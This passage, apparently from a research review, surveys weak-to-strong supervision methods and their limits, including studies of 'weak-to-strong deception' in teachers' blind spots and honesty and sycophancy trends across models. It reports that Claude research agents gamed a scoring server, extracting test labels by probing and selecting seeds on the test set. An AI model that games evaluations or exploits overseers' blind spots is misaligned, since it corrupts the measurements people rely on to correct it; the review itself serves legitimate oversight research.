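The student scored higher when a linear classifier could more accurately read the right answer from the checkpoint's internal activity. For Pythia on harmlessness, the classifier's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the student's score between checkpoints, and it predicted the score better than the usual pretraining loss did. The students were themselves linear layers on frozen checkpoints, so the two measurements differ mainly in whether the labels came from the weak teacher or from people, which makes the close relationship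 less surprising. A test with fully fine-tuned students would be more informative.

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory which, like Geng and colleagues' theorem on delta learning, describes a model as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the true one, and on hard tasks, training from there makes no progress even with true labels, unless the number of examples grows faster than the number of dimensions. Pretraining finds the direction in which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the true one, weak labels move the student closer still, until the teacher's bias prevents further progress. The proofs require the two directions to be within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of each other, depending on the case, but in simulations weak labels helped from up to about 50 degrees away. The simulations also reproduced overfitting, with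 students that trained for too long drifting back towards the teacher's error.

The researchers call pretraining essential but acknowledge that other theoretical work has found the effect without it, for example through strong regularization. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a student language model needs a fair amount of pretraining before weak labels can elicit abilities beyond the teacher's.

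Burns and colleagues found two cases in which training the student without true labels improved the results of a later step. In the first, they trained the student on ChatGPT conversations, without any ratings, before it learned reward modelling from weak labels. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. In the second, they trained a linear classifier on true labels to read the right answers to language tasks from inside the student. It scored 72% on the base model and 78% on a model that had first trained on weak labels, so the weak labels had made the correct answer easier to find despite their errors. Full fine-tuning on true labels scored 82%.

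### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the weak model labelled the same kind of data it had been trained on. People supervising a new system may instead have to judge material unlike anything they know, which Jeon and colleagues compare to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

To imitate this, they trained AlexNet on clean photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted by, for example, noise or blur. A DINO student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. They then tried naturally occurring shifts and proposed a method called RAVEN to cope with them. The figures are accuracies in percent.

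| Task and shift | Teacher | Plain student | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, different years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 66.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Medical exam questions, another country | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
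| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

The product review results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B teaching Qwen2.5-7B, and the exam question results are for the same teacher with Meditron-70B, a medical model. Students trained with plain fine-tuning scored below their teachers only on images. They stayed ahead by 0.3 to 4.6 points in all the text tests with a shift, and students trained on preferences also stayed ahead. On the three natural image shifts, plain fine-tuning recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap, compared with about 60% on ordinary photographs. It recovered between 11 and 50% in the shifted tests on text and preferences.

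RAVEN uses several teachers, usually three copies of the weak model trained from different random starts. Their scores vary much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the choice of teacher matters. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, then on all the examples, using a weighted average of the teachers' labels. As the student trains, RAVEN updates the weights to favor teachers whose labels fit the student's predictions. In most cases the most accurate teacher ended up with the highest weight, although the student trained without any true labels.

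Much of the benefit came from having more teachers. On the three image shifts, plain fine-tuning averaged 46.8%. Averaging three teachers equally raised this to 49.8%, and the full method reached 52.0%, still far below the ceiling. Learned weights can't correct a mistake that all the teachers share, and copies of one network probably share more of their mistakes than independent human experts would. When Jeon and colleagues used three different networks as teachers, RAVEN still did best among the methods they compared, but it recovered only 9.7% of the gap.

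### Errors in the teacher's blind spots

A student can outperform its teacher on average and still fail where the teacher is least able to detect it. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, where they looked for it in students trained on two objectives at once.

The main goal was to recognise the more harmless of two answers. Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 and OPT models of various sizes, and Mistral-7B in the preference training experiments. They trained one student on the weak teacher's harmlessness labels alone and another on those labels plus a conflicting goal. In the explicit version of the conflict, an extra reward pushed the student towards the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. In the more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 pairs that taught helpfulness.

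They then took every test example that the first student got right and the second got wrong. The deception score is the share of these examples that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as knowing an example if a copy trained on true labels gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. If the added goal causes errors on 200 examples, and the strong model knows 60 of them that the weak one doesn't, the score is 0.3.

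In reward modelling, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as teacher. Scores rose with the capability gap between teacher and student. The same pattern appeared in preference training, where the student was given only which answer the teacher preferred, not the teacher's probabilities.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, but this test is too lenient. If 30% of the examples at risk are ones that only the strong model knows, random errors will give a score of 0.3. This share grows as the strong model improves, so scores would rise even if the errors were random. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the teacher and found that scores grew faster than the share did, most clearly with the explicit conflict. The errors therefore seem to be concentrated in the examples that only the strong model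 knows, beyond what chance would produce.

The student's errors where the teacher is unsure may come from poor labels rather than an attempt to deceive. Those labels are often wrong or close to 50%, so the student learns the right answer less firmly and a competing goal can overturn it more easily. Yang and colleagues tried training only on labels that were correct and confident, and this did not lower the scores. But it also left the student with no labels in the teacher's blind spots, so it would not have learned those answers any more firmly. They acknowledge that wrong labels could also explain the result of their tests without a conflicting goal. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size consistently lowered the scores, but only partly. Whatever their cause, these errors are dangerous because the overseer can't catch them.

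Osooli and colleagues studied blind spots without adding a conflict. Llama-3.2-3B was the weak model and Llama-3.1-8B the strong one. They split 15,000 preference pairs from each of two safety datasets into three equal parts for training the weak model, weak labelling and testing. They trained each model either by SFT on the preferred answers or by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Their score is the share of the strong model's errors where it is confidently wrong while the weak model is unsure. They measure confidence by comparing the average log-probability per token of the right answer with that of the wrong one. A model is confidently wrong if this measure is below 0.25 and unsure if it is between 0.25 and 0.75.

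| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT | reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The strong model scored higher with reinforcement learning than with SFT in all four comparisons that held the weak model and dataset fixed. When the strong model used reinforcement learning, switching the weak model from SFT to reinforcement learning raised the strong model's score sharply on PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered it on HH-RLHF. When the strong model used SFT, the same switch raised its score slightly on both datasets.

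Osooli and colleagues found that the best warning sign of blind spots was variance in the strong model's confidence. They measured it by repeating the weak model's labelling three times. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between this variance and the blind-spot score was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. They describe the result as exploratory because there were only eight settings.

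The paper's supplementary tables give stronger reasons for caution. The strong models were wrong on 47 to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as a coin flip. At least by this measure, they had not clearly learned the preference, so their errors are weak evidence of how a capable student would fail. A confidence of 0.25 also means that the wrong answer's tokens have, on average, about three times the probability of the right answer's. A score of 0.457 could come from reinforcement learning having distorted the model's probabilities in general. The reported spread of confidence doesn't help settle this, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.117 for that setting, while the number of confident errors it counts there would require at least 0.147.

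A developer can look for blind-spot errors more directly by collecting true labels for examples on which the teacher is unsure. The developer can then compare the student with the ceiling model on those examples and on examples where the teacher is confident. If the student falls much further short of the ceiling where the teacher is unsure, its average score hides the problem. When the teachers are people, the true labels have to come from another source, such as specialists who know more than the teachers or outcomes that become clear later.

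## Correcting weak labels with what the strong model already believes

If a strong student and its weak teacher disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's answer every time, which can make a good model worse. In some of Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, students with much weaker teachers performed worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. Other methods use the disagreement to decide how far to trust each weak label. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes the potential gain from weak supervision to complementary knowledge. Because the two models answer different questions correctly, a student that starts at 60% accuracy might learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75%.

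### A loss that backs the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues' auxiliary confidence loss makes the student's current answer part of its training target:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", f_w(x) is the teacher's, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting one set of probabilities to another. Minimizing this formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

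Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, and with α at 0.75 it is 0.825. Both targets favour "yes", so the student keeps its answer.

Over the first 20% of training, Burns and colleagues raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Once α passes 0.5, the target for an example favors the student's prediction whatever the weak label is. For the largest students this happens about 13% of the way through training, so most of the correction from the weak labels has to happen before then.

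The cut-off for rounding moves with each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers count as "yes". This stops the student from confidently giving the same answer to everything, but it assumes the true answers are evenly split. Burns and colleagues had balanced their language datasets, and got poor results from related confidence losses on highly unbalanced data. A developer training a model to spot rare malicious code would need a different cut-off.

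When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level teacher with this loss, it recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap on language tasks and came close to GPT-3.5's level. Without the loss, the median recovery with the smallest teacher was about 25%. The student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases it matched the true labels more closely than the weak labels it had trained on. For smaller students, though, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

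### Tests on smaller models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the confidence loss with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. Plain weak-to-strong training worked on all 21 datasets where the models had room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of them.

By count alone, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. EleutherAI's statistical tests also used the size of each difference and gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence of a benefit. The few losses must therefore have been larger than the typical win. Burns and colleagues' results also show little effect at roughly these model sizes, so EleutherAI's results don't contradict their result for GPT-4.

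EleutherAI tested several other ways to give the student's beliefs more weight:

- An entropy loss used the student's probabilities without rounding them.
- A confidence window limited training to examples on which the student was unsure.
- In strong-to-strong training, the trained student relabelled the data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels, for two rounds.
- Simple classifiers learned to predict the weak labels from the student's internal activity. The researchers used them to answer questions directly, to drop the 10% of labels that looked most doubtful, or to relabel the whole dataset.

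None of these consistently improved on the basic method. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also warns that repeated relabelling might eventually lead the student to whatever pattern is most prominent to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

### Using weak labels only where the student doesn't know

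The confidence loss supports the student's answer even on questions it knows nothing about. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first estimate whether the student knows the answer:

1. The strong model answers questions from ARC, a science test with known answers, and the researchers record which ones it gets right.
2. A classifier attached to the same model learns to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. Its output is P(IK), the probability that "I know".
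3. On the new task, where P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer.
4. Elsewhere it trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions. The original label gets 90% of the weight.

They used Qwen-14B as the student. The table shows the performance gap recovered, in percent, on questions about science (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA).

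| Teacher | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

Selective labels did best every time, but the method also has access to true labels from ARC, which plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss do not. Lang, Huang and Li ran a control with the Qwen teacher in which the student learned P(IK) alongside the task but never used it to choose labels. This version recovered 64.4% on SciQ, 33.1% on BoolQ and 29.7% on CosmosQA. Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ and BoolQ therefore didn't require choosing between labels.

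The classifier also has to work on the new task. After training on ARC, it ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ, but only 48% of the time on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which is no better than chance. Training it on GSM8K raised this to 69%. A developer could check the classifier on a small labelled sample before using it to choose labels.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether its label is correct, and keep only the labels that score highest. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels they kept were correct, although the teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, had a test accuracy of only 52.6%. Qwen3-14B scored 87.1% after training on these labels, about the same as with true labels (87.0%). Randomly chosen weak labels already gave 86.0%, so there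 was little room for improvement. This method also needs true labels from a similar task, and it works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that searched for ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base with labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The study used three tasks:

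| Task | What the models judged | Source of training questions | Source of unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | which of two answers is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | whether a program is correct | easier TACO problems | harder TACO problems |

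Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preference and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days (800 hours of combined agent time), at a cost of about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction helped. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

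The 0.97 score is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, so they were partly using the test set to select the method. Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that scored 0.97.

### A truth probe with a consistency search

The method that scored 0.93 starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. CCS takes a question and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. One of the two statements must be true and the other false. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. It learns by minimising

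(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The calculation uses no labels, and it gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

For chat preference, the agent's version compares the same two answers in both orders:

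1. Train a probe on each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. The probe sorts examples into two groups without showing which group is "true", so choose the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each example a weight. If probe and teacher agree, use the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, use a small fraction of the lower one.
4. Sample training examples by weight and fine-tune the student on their weak labels for one pass.
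5. Make small random changes to the student's trainable weights, and move towards changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the order is swapped. This step, an evolution strategy, checks 200 unlabelled training examples at a time.
6. Repeat all of this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The weak teacher still supplies the training labels, but the student trains on few of the ones its own probe contradicts. The fifth step doesn't use the teacher and doesn't measure whether an answer is right. A student that always confidently preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on that step.

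### Combining the two opinions with Bayes' rule

Another method scored 0.78 by treating the student's initial belief as a prior and the weak label as evidence. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the weak label is "no", and the teacher is right 65% of the time. If the true answer is "yes", the teacher says "no" 35% of the time. If it is "no", the teacher says so 65% of the time. The two cases have weights of

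- "yes": 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28
- "no": 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13

The corrected probability of "yes" is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.13) = 0.68. The weak label lowers the student's confidence but doesn't change its answer. Had the label been "yes", the probability would have risen to 0.88. If the teacher were right 85% of the time, the label "no" would have changed the student's answer by lowering the probability of "yes" to 0.41. In general, the student keeps its answer when its confidence is higher than the teacher's accuracy.

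In practice, the method has to estimate both numbers without true labels:

1. Ask the untrained student to choose between the two answers, using several prompts and both orders. Its average preference for one answer over the other provides the prior.
2. Estimate the teacher's error rates for each example from the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree. The estimates are those that make the observed weak labels most likely.
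3. Combine prior and weak label by Bayes' rule, and adjust how sharp the resulting probabilities are.
4. Fine-tune the student on these probabilities.
5. Re-estimate the teacher's error rates using the trained student's predictions, recompute the labels and train again. The agent's version did this twice.

This method handles disagreement more carefully than the confidence loss, because it keeps a reliable teacher's label when the student is unsure. But it depends on the student's confidence being accurate. If the student is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.8, the correct result in the example is 0.45, and the label should have stayed "no".

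### Choosing examples that fit the student's view

The agents' third approach leaves the weak labels unchanged and trains on only half of them. Its score was 0.75. For each example, it takes an embedding, a list of numbers from inside the untrained student that represents the text, and calculates four scores:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, predicts the weak label from the embedding
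- how many of the most similar examples have the same weak label
- how many similar examples there are
- how close the teacher's confidence is to a moderate level, around 89%

The method standardises the scores, adds them with different weights, and keeps the top half of the examples while balancing the two labels. The student then trains as usual. A weak label that looks random among similar examples is more likely to be a mistake. Preferring moderate confidence is meant to avoid both shortcuts and noise.

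The agent named this "overlap density" after the overlap examples in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. The scores don't directly identify such examples, so results for one idea shouldn't count as evidence for the other.

EleutherAI had little success with a similar filter, though it removed only 10% of the data and used other tasks and models. The agents could also try many versions and keep the best. One of their simpler methods scored 0.68 by training first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. This would be a sensible baseline for more complicated methods.

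### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on chat preference and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only settings such as the learning rate. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic puts at twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code.

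A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and helpfulness data, gave a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account says the test used the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues say it used the posterior method, which scored 0.78 on chat preference and so was not the best. Wen and colleagues' version seems more reliable because they explain the failure by how that method works. If they are right, neither account reports a production test of the best method.

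Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model's preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct many labels. With a prior of 0.55 instead of 0.8, the weak label "no" from the earlier example lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.40, so the student adopts the teacher's label. The researchers had asked the model to choose with a single token, and they suspect its preferences would be clearer if it reasoned first.

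Methods from later automated research transferred better, though they addressed a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Existing benchmarks could measure those faults, whereas weak-to-strong training is meant for cases where nobody has reliable labels.

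### Raising the score without the teacher

PGR rewards accurate predictions wherever they come from, and the agents found several sources other than weak supervision:

- On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent told the student to choose it.
- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests they had written. They also grouped programs by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
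- Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test set, and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted test labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time. If PGR rose, the new answer was correct.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had predicted none of them, and capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. The shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the unfamiliar test questions, so a good score on those questions didn't rule them out. Wen and colleagues therefore let the agents optimise only on chat preference and saved the other tasks for checking transfer.

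Even when a method is legitimate, the weak labels may contribute little to its performance. A simple control is to rerun it with the weak labels shuffled. If the score hardly falls, the method is eliciting the strong model's existing beliefs, and the weak supervisor has almost no influence over what the strong model learns.

### When the student's own beliefs are wrong

Correcting weak labels with the student's own beliefs also preserves the student's errors. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on a whole class of questions where the answer is "no", and the teacher labels 65% of them correctly. Bayes' rule raises the probability of "yes" to 0.88 where the teacher was wrong and lowers it only to 0.68 where the teacher was right. The corrected labels then favour the wrong answer on every question in the class, although most of the weak labels were correct, and adding more questions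 of the same kind would not help.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove a related limit on label refinement, in which the strong model sees weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels. They treat the model as a mixture of several ways of answering and assume that alignment changes only how often it uses each one. The weak examples shift the mixture towards the intended way, but the other ways generally keep some weight, so some error remains even with unlimited data. Training directly on weak labels also leaves an error in their setting. They describe a procedure that would remove the error, but consider it impractical for real language tasks.

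A more basic problem with truth probes is that features other than truth can also be consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS's conditions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question mentions the weather, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, the lowest possible, without any information about the right answer. In the paper's experiments, the probes found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity.

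Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, some with no labels and some with labels only for an easier task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, with a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, while changing the tense of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly all methods matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true.

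Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, and weak labels might prevent some of these failures. For instance, if the teacher ignores the character's opinion, its labels will disagree with a probe that follows that opinion. But the method that scored 0.93 gives these examples very little weight, so it could discard the labels that would have corrected the student. The risk is greatest for behaviours on which the strong model is worse than the weak one, such as sycophantic agreement in Qwen3.

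Sometimes the student has no relevant belief to draw on. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, a 70B Llama model did no better than guessing, because nothing it believed about good poems favoured mentioning the sun. An organisation's own rules for its model could be just as arbitrary to the student, and then the weak labels are the only source of information about those rules.

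Relying on the student's predictions can still help when the teacher is the one using a misleading cue. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies tasks such as classifying birds in photos where the background usually predicts the label. Its proposed method retrains the student, after ordinary weak-to-strong training, on the examples where the student is most confident. The paper reports that this is effective. It presumably works only if the student's confident answers depend less on the background than the teacher's do.

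To find out which model to trust more, a developer can collect reliable labels for a few hundred examples on which the weak teacher and strong student disagree. The developer should compare their accuracy separately for each kind of question, because the student may be right about most disputed facts but wrong about most disputed cases of flattery. The developer should keep the weak labels wherever the teacher is right more often.

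## Which behaviours change from weak to strong models

Some behaviours improve fairly reliably as models become more capable, some get worse, and others show no steady trend. For example, a strong model can answer factual questions more accurately than a weak one and still flatter the user more. Training on the gap between them will tend to pass on both differences.

### Comparing two models directly

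A preference pair teaches a behaviour most directly when only one answer shows it. Suppose the strong model, whose answer is always the chosen one, flatters the user in 30% of its answers and the weak model in 20%, independently of each other. Only the chosen answer flatters in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of pairs, and only the rejected answer does in 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. The gap of 10 percentage points equals the difference between the two models' rates, and it would be the same if the models tended to flatter on the same prompts. If both models flattered equally often, as many pairs would favour flattery as oppose it, and the student would learn little about flattery however common it was.

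The simplest check is to run the same test on both models and subtract the results. Detecting a small difference takes many prompts. With 500 prompts per model and rates of 30% and 25%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so chance could explain the whole gap. With 2,000 prompts per model, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

The prompts also have to bring out the behaviour. Counting how often it appears in the training pairs isn't enough, because OLMo-3-7B became more sycophantic during a preference stage whose pairs contained hardly any visible sycophancy. Testing for every behaviour takes a lot of work, so trends across many models can help a developer decide what to test first.

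### Correlating a behaviour with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out a general method for finding such trends. Their own concern was that developers might present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The method has four steps:

1. Test many models on a set of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used twelve, covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense.
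2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety test, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

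With only two benchmarks whose scores rise together, the weights would be equal, at 0.71 each. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 above on the other would have a capability score of 1.41. A single score is a reasonable summary because models that do well on one capability benchmark mostly do well on the others. Across 26 chat models, the first component captured 70.8% of the variation.

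Spearman's correlation for n models is

1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models, from least to most capable, keep a correct answer under pressure 90, 92, 80, 83 and 70% of the time. Ranked from lowest to highest on this test, they come 4th, 5th, 2nd, 3rd and 1st. The squared differences from their capability ranks add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 36, so the rank correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, which means the more capable models tend to give in more often.

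Rates of 90.0, 90.2, 89.0, 89.3 and 88.0% would also give a correlation of −0.8, although the models would barely differ. The actual rates therefore matter too, because a strong correlation doesn't guarantee a difference large enough to teach a student much.

### What the correlations showed in 2024

The results below, in percent, are for chat models available in 2024 or earlier. A positive figure means that more capable models behaved better.

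| Test | What a high score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that a judge rates highly | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists them | −31.4 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoids biased guesses | −37.3 |
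| TAP | resists jailbreaks refined by another model | −42.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1 to −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low, even a strongly negative one, because they wanted to find benchmarks that capability gains alone would not improve. For someone training on a gap, a correlation of −67% is as informative as one of +67%. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, so the results for bias and human-written jailbreaks are compatible with no trend.

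More capable models are better at recognising what people consider wrong, but that doesn't make them behave better. In MACHIAVELLI, where models play text adventures that offer harmful ways to get ahead, the more capable models ranked lower on conduct. But scores hardly differed between models, so most pairs of weak and strong models would provide little training signal about such conduct.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the behaviour. Calibration had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy when measured by root mean squared calibration error, and 95.5% when measured by the Brier score. The Brier score adds a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but this term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1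 = 0.09 for the second. A developer who used the Brier score to choose a pair of weak and strong models would mistake better knowledge for better calibration.

### Honesty is not the same as accuracy

TruthfulQA has a similar problem, because a model can score well just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is intended to be accepted by someone.

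For each of about 1,500 propositions, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, the model received a prompt with an incentive to say something false. It was then asked about the same fact three times without any pressure. If these three answers agreed, they counted as the model's belief. Honesty was measured by comparing the statement made under pressure with this belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. An evasive answer did not count as a lie. A language model sorted the answers, and its final verdicts matched manual ones in 86.4% of 150 cases.

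Across 27 models, accuracy had an 87.3% correlation with training compute, while honesty had a −59.9% correlation. Training a student model on the gap between a large and a small model may therefore make it more accurate but also more willing to lie.

Some of the negative trend may come from the scoring. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of all propositions on which the model lies, and a model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 60% of the propositions, a large one has beliefs about 90%, and each lies about half of those. The small model's rate of lying is 30% and the large model's is 45%, although they are equally dishonest when they have a belief. A developer comparing two models on MASK should calculate the rate only for propositions on which both have a belief.

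Successive models from the same developer also don't follow the overall trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, compared with 33.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9%, compared with 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o were about level, at 43.5% and 44.5%. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. If they are right, whether the stronger model is more or less honest depends heavily on which two models a developer picks.

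### One model family from 0.5B to 72B

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes many of the differences between developers. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on three behaviours. In the sycophancy test, a character states an opinion before asking a question, and the model chooses between two answers. The truthfulness test uses TruthfulQA. The dispositions test asks about topics such as seeking power, avoiding shutdown and accepting correction.

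Canale also measured how much training it takes to correct each behaviour. To correct sycophancy, for example, the model learns to give the answer it gave when no character had stated a view. Canale fitted the compute needed to reach a fixed target as N^α, where N is model size. The last column converts α into the change in compute when model size doubles.

| Behaviour | Rate from smallest to largest model | Compute to correct it when size doubles |
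|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the stated opinion | 61% to 96% | × 1.8 |
| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | × 0.97 |
| Giving a risky answer about dispositions | 37% to 48% at every size, no trend | × 1.4 |

These models had not been through post-training, so the rise in agreement comes from the difference in size. Ren and colleagues' 2024 study also found a correlation of −65.6% for sycophancy in base models, nearly the same as in chat models. But the tests concern opinions, and most of Canale's increase came from political questions. A base model that continues a text to match a speaker's stated view may just be predicting the text well. Giving up a correct answer when a user objects is a different failure and needs a separate test.

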